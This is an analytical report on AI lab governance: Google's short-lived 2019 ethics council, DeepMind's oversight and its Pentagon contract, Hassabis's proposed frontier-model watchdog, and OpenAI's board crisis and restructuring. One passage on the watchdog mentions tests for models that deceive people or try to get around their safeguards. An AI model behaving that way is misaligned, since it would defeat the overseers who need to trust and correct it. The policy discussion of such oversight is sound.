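The employees objected that Heritage, which James led, had argued against legal protections for LGBTQ people, taken a hard line on immigration and opposed regulating carbon emissions. They wrote that by choosing her, Google showed that it valued "proximity to power" over the wellbeing of trans people and immigrants, as quoted in CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* (2019).

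The signatories also pointed out that AI systems make more mistakes about some groups than others, and that some had misidentified transgender people. One employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that when AI fails, it fails for the people Heritage's policies were already aiming to harm. The signatories wanted representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of Google's decisions, but no council member had been chosen to represent them.

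They also wrote that the person who took credit for appointing James had defended her as bringing "diversity of thought", and they rejected that defence. In the passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2019), they called it a "weaponization of the language of diversity" and wrote that by giving her a seat on the council, Google endorsed her views as worthy of inclusion in its decisions.

Gibbens drew fewer complaints. Her company made autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had recently protested against their employer's work on AI for US military drones. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have picked both women to appease its critics on the right. Pichai met President Trump around the time of the announcement, and Trump tweeted that they had discussed "political fairness". Nobody has produced evidence that the appointments and the meeting were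 connected, though the timing is suggestive.

### The case for political breadth

James (2019) responded in *The Washington Post* with *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, arguing that a company with so much control over the information Americans see should listen to a wide range of people. Conservatives suspected Google of suppressing their views in its search results, and the invitation had reassured her. She called it odd to be labelled a bigot as a 69-year-old black woman who had grown up fighting segregation. At twelve she had been one of about two dozen black children to integrate a white school in Richmond, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She wrote that the other members had lost the chance to question her about the apparent conflict between her policies and her acceptance of every person.

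Her history explains why the accusation hurt, but it does not answer the employees' point about Heritage's policies. Her stronger argument is that Google's products affect conservatives too, and that a panel whose members all think alike is likely to miss problems others would notice.

Bryson, who did not share James's politics, defended the council's design. Google told her that it had looked for people who knew things it did not, who would be blunt regardless of "political correctness", and who could listen and change their minds. She stressed that the council was not an ethics board and would have had no executive control over Google. She later linked to a study of the "wisdom of polarized crowds", which found that politically mixed groups of Wikipedia editors tended to write better articles. The study gives some support to mixed panels, but Wikipedia's editors volunteer to work together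 and can correct each other's text, a power that council members would not have had over Google's products.

Much of the disagreement was about what a seat on the council meant. The employees saw it as an honour and a share of influence, while Bryson saw it as a way for Google to hear objections it would not hear internally. Google encouraged the first view by announcing the members with a group portrait and saying it was honoured to have them. If Google wanted a broad range of views, it also had reason to appoint someone from the groups that Heritage's policies affected. A debate between that person and James would have tested Google's plans better than either could have alone.

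In a 2024 postscript, Bryson noted that Trump's allies had criticized James before she left Heritage, and that under her successor Heritage wrote Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next Republican government. James was therefore more moderate than some of the people Google might have had to deal with later. This supports Bryson's case for talking to her, but the employees objected to what Heritage already stood for in 2019.

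### Cancellation, and what Google lost

On April 4 Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). In a note added above Walker's original post, Google said that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that it would find "different ways of getting outside opinions". Futurism wrote that panelists had started to resign, but HeraldNet's *Real or artificial* counted one departure among the eight, and Acquisti is the only member known to have left.

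Google could have removed James and kept the other members, but that would have confirmed conservatives' suspicions while a Republican was president. Keeping her would have prolonged the revolt and might have led more members to leave. Google avoided the choice by closing the council, and it lost very little because the council had not yet done any work. The closure satisfied neither side. James accused Google of giving in to a "rage mob", and the employees had asked Google to improve the council, not close it.

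Bryson believed that closing the council would make everyone less safe, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked it. Google had planned to spend the whole first meeting testing a proposed policy on face recognition, and the staff she spoke to seemed deeply disturbed by what the technology could do.

That claim is probably too strong. Google had already declined to sell general-purpose facial recognition in 2018, and it could still have sent the policy to Bryson and the others for private comments the following week. But with private comments, people with different views would not have argued with each other, and the public would not have received the promised summary.

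The council would have been weak even without the dispute. Four meetings a year would have left little time to study a company of Google's size, and Google alone would have published the results. In a Vox article excerpted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), Kelsey Piper suggested that a better board would meet more often, include more of the people affected and make specific recommendations in public. Google would have to state whether it had followed them, and why. DeepMind's health reviewers had worked in much this way until Google took over the division.

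### Two panels without a hold on the company

| | DeepMind Health panel | Google's advisory council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine | Eight |
| Who chose them | Suleyman | Google |
| Pay | None at first; £6,157 a year agreed in 2018 | None |
| Budget for outside experts | £50,000 in the first year, then more | None announced |
| Right to publish | Full, with notice for some statements from 2018 | Google planned to publish a summary |
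| Reports | Two | None |
| Length of service | More than two years | Nine days |
| Who could close it | The company | The company |

Because the DeepMind Health reviewers had the right to publish, anyone can still read their questions about Alphabet and compare them with what Alphabet did. The 2019 council left only a list of names and its members' recollections. Publishing did not protect the health panel from closure, however. Its members had signed no secrecy agreements, so they could still talk afterwards, but they no longer had access to new information.

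NHS hospitals, which Google did not control, could have made that panel harder to close by requiring an independent panel with access to the work in their Streams contracts. Google would then have needed each hospital's agreement to drop it. Instead, the reviewers relied on a pledge between themselves and DeepMind that did not involve the hospitals.

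## Personal influence instead of a board: Google DeepMind, 2019 to 2026

Hassabis and Suleyman spent years negotiating over term sheets, charters and trustees, and both came to see the effort as futile, according to Mallaby's history. Their careers led them to this conclusion in different ways. Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019 and in 2022 co-founded Inflection AI as a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Inflection kept its public purpose when Microsoft hired him and most of his staff in March 2024. Microsoft also paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for the right to use its models.

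Hassabis stayed at Google. He decided that an executive whom the company's leaders trusted could do more for safety than a board.

### Hassabis's argument

In Mallaby's account, Hassabis thinks a board would fail under pressure, just when a decision about AGI mattered most. He thinks written rules would not solve this, because people who set limits in advance set them in the wrong places. He thinks it works better to earn the trust of the people who run the company and to influence each decision as it comes up.

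DeepMind's history only weakly supports the claim about boards. The board that met at SpaceX had nothing to decide. Google closed its two outside panels, but they could only advise. The founders had wanted a new kind of company because they already knew that Google could ignore or dismiss a weak board. Pressure also affects executives. Obama would not have needed Google's money, whereas Hassabis depended on Google for his staff, computing power and job. But Hassabis understood the technology and would have been hard to replace, so Google had more reason to listen to him than to a trustee.

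His argument about rules is stronger. A contract signed when Google bought DeepMind could hardly have contained a good test for AGI, and researchers still disagree about what counts. In September 2026 Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). But somebody has to revise a rule that turns out to be badly written. The founders' board would have given outsiders a part in that, while Hassabis's approach leaves it to the company.

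Trust can replace a board only if the executive hears about decisions before the company makes them and the people in charge care about his opinion even when following it is expensive. He must also be willing to oppose them and stay in a position where they will listen to him.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how often this has worked. If Hassabis talked Pichai out of a reckless launch, the public would probably never hear about it, but the decisions he agreed with or failed to prevent are visible to everyone. The public evidence therefore probably understates his influence.

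### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had caught Google off guard, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its rival laboratory inside the company. He made Hassabis chief executive of the combined Google DeepMind and Jeff Dean, who had led Brain, its chief scientist, according to Cai's Reuters report *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*.

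The merger is probably the best argument for Hassabis's approach. As head of an independent DeepMind, he would have had no authority over Brain, which could have built AGI without him. After 2023, the people most likely to build it at Google worked for him.

But the merger also made it much harder to take DeepMind out of Google. Researchers from both laboratories now built Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot, and a separation would have divided the team and the model between two companies. Hassabis also became responsible for catching up with OpenAI. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, he told his staff that they needed "greater speed" and had to "simplify the way we make decisions". A board with a veto would have made decisions slower and more complicated. By August 2026 he was describing the laboratory as "the AI engine room of Google".

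Some colleagues thought he resisted that role. Reuters reported in 2025 that some people who had worked with him said he often put science ahead of making money for Google. Three people said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective, and he shared one in 2024 for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Insiders also said he had worked against projects that could have earned Alphabet revenue or improved its position in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

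If his critics are right, he had considerable influence over how Google spent its research money, even though no board protected him. But influence over research doesn't show that he could have stopped Google from releasing a profitable but dangerous product.

### Councils of employees

Hassabis announced that the merged laboratory would have a Scientific Board to "oversee research progress and direction". Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's earliest researchers, would lead the board, which would include representatives from across the organisation. He, Dean, Legg and Zoubin Ghahramani, another research leader, were to choose its members. The announcement gave the board no separate duty to the public.

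Two internal councils dealt with safety. Google DeepMind has described a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King. It checked research projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles. Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which looked at extreme risks from very powerful systems. The company does not appear to have published either council's full membership or an example of a model that either one stopped.

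In May 2024 the laboratory also adopted a written policy for dangerous capabilities. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as a way to analyse and reduce future risks from advanced models. The framework sets capability levels at which a model could do severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack, and calls for tests to give early warning before a model reaches them. The company then has to plan security measures and limits on the model's use. A later version of the framework named both safety councils among the bodies that might review such a plan.

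Like the executives on Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, the members of these councils know the technology well but work for the company whose releases they review. Helen King, who chaired one of the councils, also co-wrote the framework's announcement. The system depends on Google's leaders wanting to hear bad news, so it has the same weakness as personal influence.

The framework is also an example of the fixed rules that Hassabis distrusts, although the company can revise it. Google had already made significant changes to its AI Principles.

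### From a ban on military work to a Pentagon contract

When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes. Google's commitments became weaker in stages:

| Date | Google's position |
|---|---|
| 2014 | No military use of DeepMind's technology |
| 2018 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| February 2025 | Human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights |
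| April 2026 | The Pentagon may use Gemini in classified work for any lawful government purpose |

The 2018 pledge was narrower than the condition of sale but covered all of Google. It followed staff protests over Project Maven, the company's work on AI for military drones. Pichai ruled out weapons and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*. That wording still allowed Google to do much other work for armed forces.

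On February 4, 2025, Google removed the pledge. Its new principles promised "appropriate human oversight" and referred to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, defended the new version in a blog post, writing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. The post did not mention the promises Google had dropped, according to an AFP report carried by Fortune (2025), which noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Senator Markey, a Democrat, objected in his office's *Letter to Google on AI principles revisions* that the post's closest reference to the change was a vague commitment to develop AI responsibly.

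There were serious arguments for the new position. A total ban on military use would have covered defences against cyberattacks, and a democracy that gives up AI weapons may be at a disadvantage against a country that builds them. In Hassabis's terms, the founders may have drawn the line in the wrong place when they sold DeepMind. But Google could have narrowed the restrictions instead of removing them. In early 2026 Anthropic kept its own restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when the Pentagon wanted it to drop them. In response, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the armed forces to stop using its products.

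Google signed its Pentagon deal at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27, 2026, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the same broad wording. A DeepMind researcher said in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that senior managers had repeatedly told staff Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands and had urged them to trust its leaders. These employees had relied on trust inside the company, as Hassabis recommends, and the contract surprised them.

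One of them, Alex Turner, had tried to use Hassabis's influence directly. Turner, a safety researcher at the laboratory for more than two years, wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon instead. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, and that it got no further before Google signed. He also asked Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots, to use his leverage against a deal, and he doubts that Dean did. Turner resigned in June.

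This is one person's account, and Hassabis may have raised the same concerns privately, in which case Google signed anyway. If he did not, he may have agreed with the deal or been saving his influence for something he cared about more. An executive who relies on goodwill has to limit his objections, since colleagues may stop listening if he objects to everything. A director with a vote can object more freely, though one who always votes no will also lose allies.

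A board might also have struggled to oversee this contract. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's own researchers worried about uses of their systems that they could not "see or verify". Outside trustees would have needed security clearances to learn much about classified work, though they could still have examined the terms before Google signed.

More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. In May 2026, London staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the CWU and Unite. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted the 2018 pledge restored, an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds and an independent ethics oversight body. The request for an oversight body closely resembled one that DeepMind's founders had made when they sold the company. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks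 through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

### The change of August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and took the new post of chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to run the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory's operations as senior vice president and reports to Pichai.

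The company presented this as a chance for Hassabis to concentrate on AGI. In memos published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had "been long discussing" a role that would let Hassabis give AGI his full attention. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". He would advise Kavukcuoglu and work with Pichai on AGI strategy.

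*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a similar account, citing two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking. They said that nobody had forced him out, that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive, and that he had been handing over Gemini work to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year.

In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. All three thought the laboratory was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said the laboratory would keep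 its own leadership and research autonomy.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hassabis may have wanted to leave daily management, and Pichai may have wanted closer control of Gemini, whose latest flagship model had missed several release dates. People close to Hassabis had reason to present the move as his choice, and the engineers could see its effects but not necessarily the reasons for it. Alphabet gave Reuters no details about what led to the changes, and there is no good evidence that Google pushed him out.

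As chief executive, Hassabis could give orders to the people building Gemini, but an Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that he would have few direct reports in his new role. A company's chair usually leads the board that appoints and dismisses its chief executive, but neither memo mentions such a board at Google DeepMind or gives Hassabis a veto over releases. Pichai described Hassabis's continuing part in models and research as advising.

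Hassabis may have more influence in this position. He no longer has to meet Gemini's deadlines, so he can argue for delaying a model without hurting his own results, and he advises Pichai directly on AGI. But Pichai can ignore the advice, and Hassabis gave up operational control when he believed AGI was near, which by his own argument is when a trusted executive matters most.

Trust is also hard to pass to a successor. Kavukcuoglu has spent 13 years at the laboratory, and there is no sign that he cares less about safety. In his memo to staff, quoted by Axios, he said the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and that his main focus was the "ambitious Gemini roadmap", which required "absolute intention and velocity". A source told Reuters that senior leaders in Google's cloud business welcomed his appointment because they expected Gemini to become more focused on products. He may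 earn as much influence with Pichai as Hassabis had, but he and each of his successors will have to earn it themselves, whereas a seat on a governing board would have given each of them the same vote.

Dean left Google the same day to start a public benefit corporation, Discovery Loop. He told The New York Times that outside a public company, he and his colleagues could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interests. He had worked at Google for 27 years and had a great deal of personal influence there, but he still saw an advantage in a different legal structure.

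Hassabis was still Google DeepMind's chair in late October 2026, and news outlets had reported no further change in his role by early December. In September he became one of three directors of the DeepMind Institute, alongside Legg and Manyika. The institute publishes essays about AGI that "should not be read as Google's official view", and it has no announced authority over what Google builds.

### A watchdog for every laboratory

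About three weeks before he stepped down, Hassabis had called for oversight that did not depend on anyone's position at Google. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that the United States create a body to test the most advanced models. He based the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that is funded by the securities industry and polices American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency.

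The body would choose benchmarks and decide what scores made a model "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

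In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted the watchdog to start work before the end of 2026, with a majority of independent board members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The month before, the Trump administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models. With no established procedure to follow, the company had needed two and a half weeks to negotiate their release. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call".

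The proposed body would differ from the nine-seat board that he and Suleyman had tried to get from Google:

| | DeepMind's proposed board | Hassabis's proposed testing body |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | One laboratory | Every developer of a frontier model |
| Independent members | Three of nine | A majority |
| What it would examine | Budgets, appointments, research and products | Models close to release |
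| What it could stop | Any plan that needed the directors' approval | A release in the United States, once testing is compulsory |
| Who would pay | Google | Mostly the AI industry |
| Who could abolish it | Alphabet, unless the company's constitution prevented it | The US government |

A regulator has a clear advantage when companies are racing. If one company's board delays a model, competitors can release theirs and take its customers. Hassabis wrote that the industry was in "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and was not giving itself enough time to deal with the risks. Even complete influence over Google would not have stopped that race. The body he proposed would have a board that Alphabet could not dismiss, and it would test frontier models from every country, whether private or open for anyone to download, so a careful company would lose less by waiting.

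But such a regulator would see less than a company's directors, who can ask why the laboratory is training a model, how employees use it before release and which customers will get it. The proposed tests begin shortly before release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without submitting it. The regulator would probably have had no authority over the Pentagon contract, and because the government would supervise it, it would be poorly placed to object to what the government does with AI. A company board and a regulator would therefore be more useful together than either alone.

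The regulator's independence would also depend on details that Hassabis left open. The companies would provide most of its funding and at first help design its tests. He wanted it to develop secret tests later, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Three policy experts argued in Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this regulator's design would determine whether it worked.

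The proposal is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's case against boards, because it relies on independent experts to resist pressure and on thresholds set in advance. He could answer that the body would update its tests, perhaps every three months, and that no single company would own it. That answer is reasonable, but it supports independent boards that can revise their rules, which is close to what he once wanted for DeepMind.

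In October he sounded more sceptical of regulation. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese summary of his interview with The Wall Street Journal, 程 (2026) reports that he rejected attempts to regulate technology that people do not yet fully understand, because he thinks bad rules do more harm than none. The remark was translated and may have lost some context. It could be consistent with his July plan, which begins with voluntary tests and makes them compulsory only after they have worked. Until then, a laboratory could decline to submit a model without any penalty under the plan.

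## OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI launched as a Delaware charity in December 2015, four months after Musk hosted DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. Because OpenAI had no owner, its directors had full legal control over it, whereas DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google, their company's owner, for a board that could refuse it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

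### A charity in charge of a company

A charity has no shareholders to elect or remove its board. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive or another director. They owed their fiduciary duty to the charity's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

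Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the charity's control. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) explains that investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion over time. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that Microsoft got no vote because OpenAI gave investors no board seats. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

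The charity also reserved AGI for itself. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when a system had reached it. The reported agreement between DeepMind and Google had a similar threshold, but neither company ever disclosed who would decide when it had been met.

Altman presented the board's power as a reason to trust him. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told an interviewer in June 2023. By then the board was shrinking from the nine members it had at the start of the year, who included Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and CIA officer. Hoffman left over possible conflicts with his AI investments, Hurd left to run for president, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Musk's companies, also resigned. OpenAI did not replace them, which left six members and reduced the votes needed for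 a majority from five to four.

### The plan for a board elected by the world

In a 2016 *New Yorker* profile, Altman had proposed a very different method of choosing overseers, saying OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He added that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. In 2024, Marcus reprinted the remark in *Sam Altman, then and now* and asked what had happened to the wide swaths of the world.

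In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of asking the public how AI should behave. This was the closest OpenAI came to holding an election. Participants could influence a model's rules if OpenAI chose to listen, but they could not appoint or remove directors.

Delaware allows a nonprofit corporation to have members who vote for its directors, so an election would have been legally manageable. Running it would have been much harder, because OpenAI would have had to identify voters in countries that restrict its products, stop governments and rich campaigners from buying the result, and persuade enough people to take part. It could have started by electing a few directors, or with panels of citizens chosen by lot.

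The board was hurt in 2023 by the question of why four people hardly anyone had heard of should decide the company's future. Elected directors would have had an answer, but they would have faced the same threat of staff resignations.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four directors voted to dismiss Altman and remove him from the board. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a policy centre in Washington. The four directors also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as board chair, and he resigned from the company that evening.

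The board said in its announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, apart from any loyalty to him. Investors were about to buy employees' shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, tried to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board replaced her on Sunday night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

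Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory and was ready to hire their colleagues too. Fortune (2023) reported that over the rest of that Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Sutskever changed sides and signed it.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Confino (2023) wrote in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks 'ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class'* that Altman had secured a more favourable board. The departing directors won agreement that Altman and Brockman would stay off the new board for the time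 being and that an outside law firm would investigate what had happened.

### The directors' reasons and Altman's reply

Toner gave the fullest account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. By her account, the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She said that in the autumn of 2023, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Two executives then gave the board their own evidence. The directors acted without warning because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

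Sutskever's testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit supports part of this account. Sutskever said he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called Altman's pattern of deception, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Five witnesses called Altman dishonest, and Altman admitted under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie". But some of the witnesses had fallen out with him, and Musk ran a competitor to OpenAI.

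Altman has called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He apologised for how he had handled the dispute with Toner, though he said he had believed she was harming OpenAI. The law firm WilmerHale investigated his dismissal, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

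This conclusion is compatible with much of what Toner said, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer believes even if his conduct does not require it. The new board had a strong interest in the finding, since it had just taken Altman back. Outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence.

It is also unclear how much the dismissal was about safety. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, mention AI safety as a reason offered for it, but WilmerHale found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Safety and trust overlap, because directors who meet a few times a year depend on the chief executive to tell them about risks and cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust what he says.

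### What the directors could and could not do

Investors could not have removed the four directors that week. They had no vote and little prospect of winning a lawsuit, and the staff's letter had no legal force. The directors could have refused every demand and kept control of the charity, its subsidiary and the software.

The board could not have kept the people who knew how to run OpenAI. Almost all the staff could have taken jobs elsewhere, and Microsoft owned the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and already had a licence to use those models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of OpenAI a few days later, "We are below them, above them, around them."

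During the crisis, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever's sworn testimony in 2025, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She was legally right, because the charity existed to benefit humanity and its directors had no duty to preserve a company that endangered people. But the threat was effective because Altman and his colleagues would have kept building AI at Microsoft, with no charity in charge, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in.

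The directors might have fared better if they had published examples of what Altman had concealed, agreed on a lasting successor and won over senior staff before the vote. They did none of this, and employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. But even with a full explanation, employees' jobs and shares would still have been worth more with Altman in charge. Toner and McCauley later wrote that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called for regulation.

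### The people who joined afterwards

The new board first looked for people with experience of government and large organisations. It added three members in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board on the same day. OpenAI emphasised the three new members' background in leading global organisations and dealing with complicated regulation. A LessWrong post, *What do we know about the AI knowledge and views*, pointed out that almost nothing was known about their opinions on AI.

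| Director | Background | Joined | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | November 2023 | Chairs both the charity's and the company's boards |
| Larry Summers | Former US treasury secretary and president of Harvard | November 2023 | Left in November 2025 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Sits on both boards |
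| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Sits on both boards |
| Fidji Simo | Chief executive of Instacart | March 2024 | Left the board and became an OpenAI executive in 2025 |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | Sits on both boards |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | Sits only on the charity's board |
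| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | January 2025 | Sits on both boards |
| David Vélez and Robin Vince | Heads of the banks Nubank and BNY | July 2026 | Sit on both boards |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and US government adviser | September 2026 | Sits only on the charity's board |

Summers was the closest OpenAI came to a figure like Obama or Gore. He knew Washington and could speak with authority about AI's effect on jobs, and both sides in the negotiations were willing to accept him. But a company that relies on a famous overseer's reputation is exposed if he loses it, and Summers resigned after a congressional committee released his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

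OpenAI recruited Nakasone for his knowledge of computer security, which it needed as its models became targets for foreign spies. He had run both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US military's Cyber Command, which is more relevant experience than most politicians would have brought. He joined the board's safety committee. Edward Snowden, who had exposed the NSA's mass surveillance, called the appointment a betrayal of the public.

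D'Angelo, Altman and these newcomers made up a board of eleven in late 2026. Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman has over $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. It also reports that he and D'Angelo both own part of the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after OpenAI restructured. Although such interests do not prove that a director has favoured a supplier, they make it harder to call the board disinterested. The founders had wanted a charity in 2015 partly to avoid this problem.

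### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to take control away from the charity. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the charity would keep a minority stake and spend its money on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had the power to challenge the plan in court. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the charity in charge. It completed a revised restructuring on October 28, 2025.

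The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake in the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI removed the cap on profits. OpenAI's *Our structure* presents the change as a way to raise money and attract staff while keeping "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

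The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before changing its mission, selling most of its assets or creating new shares that could elect directors. The directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues, but they may weigh both on other issues.

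The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, has the most direct power. A contract gives it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt the release of a model even if the model has passed the company's own risk tests. Its chair, Kolter, is not allowed to join the company's board, but he can attend the board's meetings and must receive the same information as its members.

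| Power | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation | Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board |
| Removing them | The Foundation, or two-thirds of the shareholders | Shareholders could punish a director for being too cautious |
| Halting a release | The Safety and Security Committee | Its members are part-time and have no known staff of their own |
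| Approving a sale or a new mission | The Foundation | It could agree to either one |
| Enforcing the conditions | The two attorneys general | They answer to voters in two states |

OpenAI does not control California, the other party to its memorandum. Google, by contrast, controlled both parties to its contract with DeepMind, a problem that DeepMind's founders never solved. Neither OpenAI nor California can end the memorandum alone, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a sale, a new mission or a reduction in its own rights. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

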